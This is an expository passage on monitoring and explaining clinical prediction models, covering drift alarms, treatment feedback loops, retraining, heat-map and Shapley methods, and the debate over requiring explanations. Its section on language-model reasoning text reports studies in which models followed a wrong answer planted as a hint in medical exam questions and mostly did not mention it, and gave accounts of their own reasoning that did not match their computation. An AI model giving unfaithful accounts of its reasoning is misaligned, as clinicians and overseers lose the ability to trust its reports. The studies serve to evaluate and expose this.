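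In the experiments, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. When noise gradually degraded a set of photographs, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a method that used only the labels. A method without labels raised no alarm. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about 530. Some of the questions were medical, but none of the tests used a hospital risk model.

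These delays are long for a clinic. With one expert label a day, the new method would have taken five months to detect the first problem and seven to detect the second. One reason is that the method averages the error since the start. Suppose a model's error is 10% for 300 days and then rises to 20%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average reaches 15% only after another 300 days. Restarting the average every few months would help, but each restart creates another chance of a false alarm.

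### Control charts and simulated shifts

Control charts come from manufacturing, where data are much more uniform than hospital data. A common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up how far each result exceeds its usual level plus a small allowance. The total never goes below zero, so a long period of good results does not mask a recent decline as it would in an average. A CUSUM of accuracy requires true outcomes, and the standard version does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

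The Bern pilot used a CUSUM chart to track the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women over 18-day periods. In one period the difference reached 0.311 and the chart briefly crossed its warning level. Noori and colleagues think the likely cause was the small number of patients in each period. They had also estimated the normal variation from only two periods, so the warning level was uncertain.

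Engineers can test a model under simulated shifts without new outcomes. They take old cases with known outcomes, apply the change observed in the inputs, and measure how the model's accuracy changes. They first have to know what caused the change, as with the monitors that read blood pressure too low. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a database error replaces their activity with zeros.

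Researchers estimated a model's new F1 score by giving more weight to past users who resembled the current ones. The estimate was off by 0.01 when users' behaviour had really changed. When a database error had caused the change in the data, the estimate was off by 0.16, whereas assuming that the score had not changed would have been off by 0.09.

### How a successful model can look wrong

Even complete and prompt outcome data can mislead, because clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and correctly predicts that, without treatment, 40% of the flagged patients and 2% of the others would have an event. Doctors treat every flagged patient, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of their events.

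| | If nobody is treated | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Events among 900 other patients | 18 | 18 |
| PPV | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 36% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The model has not changed, and 30 patients have avoided the event, but a manager who looked only at the right-hand column might switch the model off. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model based on health records and found that the AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In a separate simulation, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and the observed PPV about 65% below.

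Alarms can change a model's inputs too. In Bern, staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory failure alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. BEACON's score depends partly on how recent the last test is, so an alarm might affect later scores. However, the patient's deterioration could have caused both the alarm and the test.

When a deep network is used to detect disease on scans, treatment after the scan does not change whether a tumour was there, but doctors are more likely to do a biopsy if the network flagged something. Cancers that it missed may stay undiagnosed for months, which makes its sensitivity look higher than it is. Having radiologists review a random sample of unflagged scans would reduce this bias.

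### Self-fulfilling prophecies

A harmful model can also keep looking accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy at the end of life. The hospital uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it. Withholding the treatment makes the early deaths that the model predicted more likely.

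Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group, but without it only 20 in the second group survive. The new policy of withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months. The model's AUROC still rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

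Whether a rising or falling AUROC is a good sign can depend on whom the hospital treated before it used the model. In a preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) studied hospitals that used to treat everyone or no one, and a model that adds a single yes-or-no characteristic. If the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats patients at high risk of a bad outcome, a falling AUROC means the model helped. If it used to treat everybody and now treats only those at high risk, a falling AUROC means the model did harm. These rules may not hold in a real hospital, where treatment already varied between patients.

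In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would at least show that something had changed, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. It would not show whether the change was good. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model with perfect calibration both before and after deployment has not changed the predicted outcome for any group. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which seems too strong. If the hospital had withheld radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have been the same and those patients would have avoided the side effects.

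### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Suppose the hospital with the successful model retrains it on last year's records, in which 10% of flagged patients had the event. The new model predicts a 10% risk for similar patients. If the alert threshold is 20%, these patients no longer trigger alerts, doctors stop treating them, and the event rate returns to 40%. Retraining on the records from that year would bring the alerts back.

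Adjusting only the intercept also causes errors. The model predicted 58 events and the hospital recorded 28, so the adjustment would lower every predicted risk until the predicted total was 28. The predicted risk for flagged patients would fall from 40% to about 21%. For the other 900 patients, it would fall from 2% to 0.8%, although their real risk is still 2%.

In the radiotherapy example, retraining reinforces the harm because the new model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours instead of 40%, which looks like an even better reason to withhold treatment.

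Adding treatment as another input does not reliably solve this. Sicker patients get more treatment, so an ordinary model may associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues warn that its predicted risk could then rise for patients whose outcomes have improved.

Developers can instead build a model that estimates a patient's risk both with and without treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* says that such models should ideally learn from randomised trials, but can use ordinary records if developers adjust for why some patients got treatment and others did not. *Making predictions under interventions* cautions against the common shortcut of entering the values a patient is expected to have after treatment, such as a lower blood pressure, into an ordinary risk model, because this does not accurately estimate the treatment's effect.

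### Measuring accuracy when treatment works

The most direct way to find out what would happen without alerts is to withhold them from some patients at random. In the example with 1,000 patients, withholding alerts from a tenth of them would leave about 10 high-risk patients without a warning. If nobody treated those 10, about four would have the event instead of one. To estimate the PPV to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital would need around 100 high-risk patients without alerts, and about 30 of them would have an event that treatment could have prevented. Withholding alerts is very hard to justify if the treatment clearly works, and Ansari and colleagues note that it becomes even harder once the alerts are part of standard care.

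Randomising wards or clinicians is easier to defend when the model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to test whether using a model is safe, because it compares patients' outcomes directly. The Bern team is testing BEACON this way in a trial where units of the intensive care department switch between periods with and without alerts. But once such a trial ends and everyone gets alerts, outcomes will again reflect the effects of treatment.

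Causal modelling avoids withholding alerts by estimating how many events they prevented. Ansari and colleagues derive the correction:

true PPV = observed PPV + (events prevented per patient / share of patients flagged)

In the example, treatment lowers flagged patients' risk by 30 percentage points, and the share of patients treated rises from 0% to 10%. The alerts therefore prevent 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 events per patient. This gives a true PPV of 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40, the correct value.

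The corrected PPV depends heavily on the assumed effect of treatment. If the hospital assumed that treatment lowered the risk by only 20 percentage points, it would calculate a PPV of 30%. Estimating that effect from records requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that all these factors have been included. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, so it can't be used for the Epic sepsis model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes. Ansari and colleagues have shown that the correction works in simulations, where they knew the true answer.

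When good randomised trials have already tested a treatment, causal modelling is probably the better choice, because the trials provide an estimate of the treatment's effect. If nobody knows how well the treatment works, a hospital has more reason to randomise and risks less by doing so.

### Choosing an update

Before updating a model, a hospital should check whether it can repair the data. At Clalit, the natural fix was to convert the new LDH values to the old scale. Changing the model's intercept would have altered every patient's risk because of an error in one input. If the model itself needs to change, the options from least to most invasive are:

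| Update | What changes | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | One number that raises or lowers all risks | Perhaps 100 events for a rough correction | Hiding a faulty input or a problem in one group |
| Intercept and slope | Two numbers | More events, across the range of risks | A wrong slope if there are few high-risk patients |
| Refit | All the weights, with the same inputs | About as much as building a new model | Overfitting, and learning from outcomes the model has changed |
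| Replace | The inputs, the type of model or both | As for a refit, plus a new validation and silent trial | New failures that nobody has seen yet |

For a rare event, an intercept based on 100 events gives odds accurate to within about 20%, but with 25 events the odds could be off by nearly half. If the AUROC has fallen, changing the intercept or slope cannot restore it. Developers can also retrain only the last layer of a deep network, which needs less data than a full refit because it involves far fewer weights.

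Hospitals have little guidance on when to make these changes. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring. However, thresholds for action and responses to problems were poorly standardised, and there was little evidence from systems in routine use.

A sensible precaution is to run the updated model in a silent trial alongside the old one and keep the old version in case the new one fails. The hospital should also reconsider the alert threshold, because an update that raises the predicted risks puts more patients above it, as recalibration did for ADNEX.

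## How explanation methods work and whether they are faithful

When a model's accuracy falls or a doctor disagrees with a prediction, someone will usually ask how the model reached its output. Developers use "explanation" for three quite different answers.

A readable model, such as the eight-predictor regression for death after a heart attack, needs no separate explanation because a person can follow its calculation. A post hoc explanation, such as a heat map over an X-ray, comes from a separate method applied after the model has made its prediction. General documentation describes the whole model, including its purpose, training data and test results. A doctor can learn from it that the developers trained the model only on adults, but not why a particular patient scored 0.34.

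### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if a clinician finds it sensible. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary dataset where every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" marker and every X-ray without one has an "L". A network trained on it relies entirely on the markers. A heat map that highlights the marker is faithful, but a radiologist would find it absurd. A method that highlights bones at random would look more plausible and would sometimes land on the fracture, but it would be unfaithful because the network never used the bones.

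Researchers often measure only how plausible an explanation looks. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from a chest X-ray model and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 heat maps came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. The ratings also cannot measure whether the model relied on the highlighted areas.

### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

The simplest heat map shows how much the network's score for a disease would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

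importance of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient is 2. The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a tumour is so obvious that the score has levelled off, making it slightly fainter barely changes the score, so the gradient for its pixels may be close to zero even though removing the tumour would lower the score sharply.

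Grad-CAM, probably the most common method in medical imaging, highlights regions instead of single pixels. It uses the network's last feature maps, which are coarse grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For example, one common convolutional network turns a 320 × 320 X-ray into 1,024 feature maps of 10 × 10 cells. Grad-CAM then works as follows:

1. For each feature map, calculate the gradient of the disease score at every cell and take the average. This is the map's weight, αₖ.
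2. At each cell, multiply the value in each feature map by that map's weight, and add the results.
3. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid over the image.

heat at cell (u, v) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(u, v))

Suppose there are only two feature maps, weighted 0.5 and −1. A cell with values of 4 and 1 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and is highlighted. A cell with values of 1 and 2 gets 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which becomes 0.

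Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that in many convolutional networks the totals from step 2 add up to the disease score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. In those networks, the map before step 3 is an exact breakdown of the score by location, but it doesn't show what the network found at each location. A bright patch over the heart could be a response to an enlarged heart or to a pacemaker. Each cell also draws on a wide area around it, so the evidence may lie partly outside the patch.

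### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works with any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of a patient's data, for example by changing laboratory values or hiding parts of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple regression, g, to the model's outputs, f, by minimising:

Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

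Here z is an altered copy, and copies that resemble the original count for more in the regression. The regression's weights are the explanation, and they depend on how developers define closeness and alter the data. Chapagai and colleagues made 1,000 copies of each X-ray and hid regions by replacing them with zeros. Real X-rays do not have such regions, so the network's response to the copies may be weak evidence of how it processes a patient's scan.

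Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In a prediction model, they divide the gap between a patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk. The method reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

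Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs revealed before input i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. A model with 48 inputs has more than 280 trillion possible sets, so SHAP, the usual software, uses shortcuts or approximations.

Correlated inputs cause a problem. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10%, plus 20 percentage points if creatinine is high and 10 points if the patient is over 70. Half of all patients have high creatinine and, independently, half are over 70. The record also contains urea, another blood test of kidney function, which is high exactly when creatinine is high. The model does not use urea. The average prediction is 25%. A patient over 70 with high creatinine and high urea has a predicted risk of 40%, so there are 15 points above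 the average to divide among the inputs.

Age adds 5 points in any order. If creatinine comes before urea, creatinine raises the expected prediction by 10 points and urea adds nothing. If urea comes first, its value implies that creatinine is high, so urea adds the 10 points and creatinine adds nothing. Averaging over all orders gives creatinine and urea 5 points each.

Another version of the method fills in the unknown inputs with values from randomly chosen patients, regardless of the known inputs. This breaks the correlation, so revealing urea changes nothing.

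| Input | Credit if correlations are kept | Credit if correlations are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Age over 70 | 5 points | 5 points |
| High creatinine | 5 points | 10 points |
| High urea | 5 points | 0 points |

The right-hand column is more faithful because the model never uses urea. But calculating it requires running the model on combinations of high urea and normal creatinine, which do not occur in this population, and a more complex model could give odd predictions for them. A doctor who sees the middle column might wrongly conclude that the model uses both tests. Reporting a combined 10 points for kidney function avoids the problem. In either version, the credit does not mean that lowering the patient's creatinine would lower the risk.

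### Counterfactuals and concept bottlenecks

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Suppose a logistic regression gives a patient a total of −1.0, which is a risk of 27%, and the alert threshold is 20%. The total has to fall by about 0.4 to stop the alert. If each extra point of blood pressure lowers the total by 0.02 and each unit of lactate raises it by 0.4, then a blood pressure 20 points higher or a lactate one unit lower would have prevented the alert. Anyone can check both statements by running the model again, so they are faithful to the model for the changes they describe. But a model with many inputs has many counterfactuals, and the software has to choose which to show. Counterfactuals also describe how the model's output would change, not how treatment would affect the patient.

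A concept bottleneck model builds the explanation into the prediction. For a knee X-ray, a network might first score named findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A simple formula then uses only those scores to grade the arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the network has wrongly reported bone spurs can correct the score and get a new grade.

Somebody still has to label the findings in the training images, and the network producing the scores is still opaque. The scores can also carry hidden information, such as which hospital an image came from. If the network gives bone spurs a score of 0.61 at one hospital and 0.63 at another, the formula's prediction could depend on that difference.

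### Tests that change the network or the image

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heat map should change completely. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

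In another test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Some of their heat maps still followed the object's outline closely enough that an analyst might have accepted them.

The result for guided backpropagation may depend partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed the weight test. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it describes them correctly. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the test on two chest X-ray networks, and Grad-CAM passed on both.

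Deletion tests are more demanding. Researchers remove the parts of an image that a heat map ranks highest and measure how fast the network's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven explanation methods this way on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches either by painting over them or by excluding them from the network's calculation. The scores below are the average area under the confidence curve, so lower is better.

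| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches excluded from the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When patches are blacked out, all three methods look about as bad as random removal, probably because the black patches themselves disrupt the network. When the patches are excluded instead, all three clearly beat random removal. A developer could therefore make the same heat map look useless or fairly good by choosing how to delete patches. The network was right about only 57% of the scans, so the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network, but the test's results probably depend on how patches are deleted in other settings too.

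### Heat maps compared with radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heat map methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. A heat map scored a hit if its brightest point was inside the outline.

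Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 66%. The radiologists had an advantage because they knew which findings were present. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network's AUROC was 0.969, but the heat map's brightest point landed on the device 36% of the time. When it missed, either the network had relied on something other than the device or the heat map was wrong, and this test cannot distinguish the two.

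Results on three-dimensional scans can be worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can be used to detect wrong predictions. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding that a network flagged, they measured how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest. If correct predictions tend to have more sensible heat maps, the maps should be more concentrated on the chest for correct flags than for false ones.

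| Convolutional network | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag has the more concentrated map | 48% | 49% | 62% |
| Correct flag is further above the threshold | 65% | 61% | 69% |

These figures are AUROCs written as percentages, so 50% is chance. The heat map was uninformative at two of the three sites, while the network's confidence was modestly useful at all three. Adding the heat map measure to an error detector based on confidence improved its AUROC by at most 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse.

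False alarms usually come from something in the lungs that looks like disease, so even a perfectly faithful map would look reasonable. The study reduced each map to a single number and had no human readers, so a radiologist might still notice something in the maps that the number doesn't capture.

Explanation methods also disagree. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which maps were most concentrated on the chest (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), but LIME agreed poorly with both (0.06 to 0.45). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM was the outlier. Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, because hiding a region and calculating a gradient measure different things. But a doctor normally sees only one map, and what it shows depends partly on which method the developer picked.

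### The reasoning text of language models

A large language model can write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The model produces each word from the words before it, so this reasoning can influence the answer. But it may not, and it can omit the factors that did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model's internal activity combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation, but when asked for its method, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

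Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's chain of thought as a record of its computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on this assumption for a central claim.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. One experiment added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

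| | Accuracy without hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

The models used the hint, an answer planted in the exam question, so an explanation that left it out was unfaithful. Mentioning the hint did not stop Claude from following it. The exam setup is artificial, but a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis could have a similar effect.

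In another experiment, the models quoted the part of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a question often contains several clues to the same answer. If fever and a stiff neck both suggest meningitis, removing either one may not change the answer even if the model used both.

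Afolabi and colleagues also report that blanking out text corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did a similar test with six models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23% of the time. The rate was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), which they call a paradox. A simpler explanation may be that easy questions contain more redundant clues, and that answers that vary from run to run will sometimes change no matter what the researchers remove.

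Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, dealt with random variation by collecting 50 answers to each version of a question. They define faithfulness as a correlation:

faithfulness = correlation(effect of each concept on the answers, how often explanations cite it)

A faithfulness score of 1 means that a model's explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects on its answers. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, but the margins of error were wide and all three models are now old. One question described a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than anything else in the question, but the explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

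Newer models may more often disclose what influenced their answers, at least in some settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave models cues about which answer the user preferred. In one condition, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged following the cue in 15% of cases with low reasoning effort and 82% with high effort. It followed the cue about equally often at both levels. Some of the increase in acknowledgement may be due to length, because longer text gives a grader more chances to find one.

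*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models, found that models often acknowledged a hint in their thinking text but not in the final answer, so users who see only the answer may not learn about the hint. Neither this study nor the previous one was medical.

A doctor can check whether a model's written argument is sound, for example by noticing that it misquotes a laboratory result, but this does not show whether the argument produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that grading what a model wrote cannot reveal the cause of its answer, so testers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

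### Rudin's argument and the asthma example

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and a doctor cannot tell which one. Rudin also argues that a dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable.

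The first argument works best against methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. A counterfactual is a much narrower claim, which can be exactly true. The second argument is a claim about data, so it has to be tested on each kind of data. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also favours readable models in medicine, because he thinks opacity matters mainly when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or to combine its output with a clinician's judgement.

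*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example in favour of readable models. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. Sending these patients home because of this pattern would have endangered them. The researchers decided not to use the network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not see what else it had learned.

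Testing on more patients would not necessarily have exposed the problem, since other hospitals also treated these patients aggressively and the predictions would have been accurate there too. Someone had to see the rule and know enough medicine to object. A post hoc method might also have revealed the problem, for example by showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk for many patients. The example therefore supports inspecting a model before using it more strongly than it supports using only readable models.

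Caruana and colleagues later used a generalised additive model, which replaces each fixed weight in a logistic regression with a curve:

total = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can look at each curve and correct any that are unsafe. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be riskier, because related inputs, such as asthma drugs, could reproduce its effect.

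### Whether readability costs accuracy

On patient-record data, readable models often lose little or no accuracy. Caruana and colleagues' readable model, which used some pairs of inputs as well as single ones, predicted pneumonia deaths with an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared logistic regression with machine learning methods, including tree ensembles and neural networks, across 71 clinical studies. They found no average difference in AUROC in the comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning looked better mainly in those with a high risk.

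Many of those datasets were small and had few inputs, which favours regression. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a tree ensemble, outperformed version 1, a regression, in all four health systems that compared them. But hospitals had also tuned version 2 on their own patients, so the type of model may explain only part of the improvement. A regression with thousands of inputs is also very hard to interpret.

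Regression on raw pixels is not a serious option for images, so researchers try to make part of a deep network interpretable. MedicalPatchNet, a network by Wienholt and colleagues, divides a chest X-ray into 64 patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Each patch's contribution is therefore known exactly, without a separate explanation method. The comparison below is between MedicalPatchNet and an ordinary version of the same network that processes the whole image.

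| | MedicalPatchNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 10 findings | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| AUROC, all 14 labels | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Brightest point inside the radiologists' outline | 49% | 38% (Grad-CAM) |

Accuracy fell slightly overall but noticeably for pneumonia, where larger patches worked better. In one false alarm for a collapsed lung, the map clearly traced a chest tube, which revealed the kind of shortcut described earlier.

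MedicalPatchNet is only partly interpretable. Its map shows which patches counted and by how much, but a deep network still produces each patch's score. The model also cannot combine signs that are far apart in the image, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs. Wienholt and colleagues tried two other, more ambitious designs, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples. With the default settings, one performed close to chance and the other made meaningful predictions for only a few of the 14 labels.

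## How clinicians use predictions and explanations

A doctor who sees a risk score can follow it, ignore it or look for more information. Many clinicians and lawmakers think each prediction should have to come with an explanation so that the doctor can choose well. Others think such a requirement would do little good and some harm. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers that argue for or against the requirement and found no consensus and no trend toward one.

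### The case for requiring explanations

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Clinicians answer for the decisions they make with a model's help.
2. To answer for a decision, a clinician must be able to judge whether the prediction behind it is sound for this patient.
3. An explanation of the prediction lets the clinician judge that.
4. Hospitals should therefore use only models that explain their predictions.

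Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, points out that no prediction, however accurate, is enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on what the patient values. A patient might refuse the treatment with the best predicted result because it would end an activity that matters to them. The clinician has to help the patient weigh that loss against the predicted benefit.

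Blackman and Veerapen agree that black-box models should not make decisions on their own. But they think many people who argue for explanations treat a model that only advises a clinician as if it made the decision.

### Whether a clinician has to judge each prediction

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods cannot justify relying on a single prediction. It calls instead for rigorous validation in many different populations, showing that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not fare worse.

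The philosopher Alex John London, a leading opponent of requiring explanations for models, argues that doctors already rely on treatments and tools they cannot fully explain. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades without knowing exactly how it works, because they had good evidence that it worked. Most doctors also could not explain how an MRI scanner produces a picture. On this view, it is a double standard to require explanations for models but not for drugs or scanners.

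Validation of a model, like a drug trial, describes the average patient rather than the one being treated. A PPV does not show which alerts are false, and a trial may show that a drug helps one patient in five without showing which one. This is a common objection to relying on validation, but doctors prescribe such drugs anyway and watch what happens.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker because a pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a different image file format made the Toronto kidney network flag every kidney. A model's validation can therefore go out of date much more easily than a drug trial. However, a silent trial revealed the file format problem without any doctor having to interpret an explanation.

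Clinicians have other ways to question a single prediction. Blackman and Veerapen suggest comparing the patient with the people in the training data, much as a doctor checks whether a drug trial included patients like theirs. A doctor can also repeat a doubtful blood test or examine the patient again. A responsible clinician plausibly needs some way to question a prediction, but it is much less plausible that they need an account of the model's calculation to do so.

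### What an explanation can tell a clinician

Holm describes what Ghassemi and colleagues call the interpretability gap. A heat map does not show what the network responded to in the highlighted area, so the clinician has to infer it. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow there will naturally assume the network responded to the shadow, although it may have responded to a tube. The map then makes the radiologist more confident without good reason.

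In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that a post hoc explanation may be unfaithful to the model and so can give people a false impression that they understand it, which they call "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. They want regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users use it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They also suggest letting clinicians change the inputs and see how the output changes.

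Holm replies, as do Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's calculation. Scientists learn from simplified models that are false, such as the ideal gas law. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and their colleagues still rely on those reasons. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

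The comparison with science has limits. Physicists know fairly well when the ideal gas law stops being accurate, but a doctor usually can't tell whether a heat map is misleading. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to meet the standard of validated scientific models.

The case for giving explanations to developers is stronger. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi herself recommends using them to audit models for flaws and biases. A developer can examine thousands of heat maps, notice that many highlight chest drains, and edit the images to test whether the drains matter, whereas a doctor has one map and perhaps a minute to look at it. *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, a 2023 editorial, summarises the related view that accuracy is enough for the current patient and that the best reason to seek explanations is to improve care for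 future patients.

Babic and colleagues warn that requiring explainability might also exclude the most accurate models for images and genetic data, which are often the hardest to approximate with a simple explanation. Blackman and Veerapen point out that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true of the model alone, but the patient's care depends on the accuracy of the clinician who uses it.

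### Reasons that patients ask for

Some authors base the requirement for explanations on the patient's right to take part in the decision. Holm borrows an example in which a model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the model is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranks this operation above less drastic treatments. Holm thinks this information is not enough for a shared decision, although validation alone may be enough for other kinds of decision.

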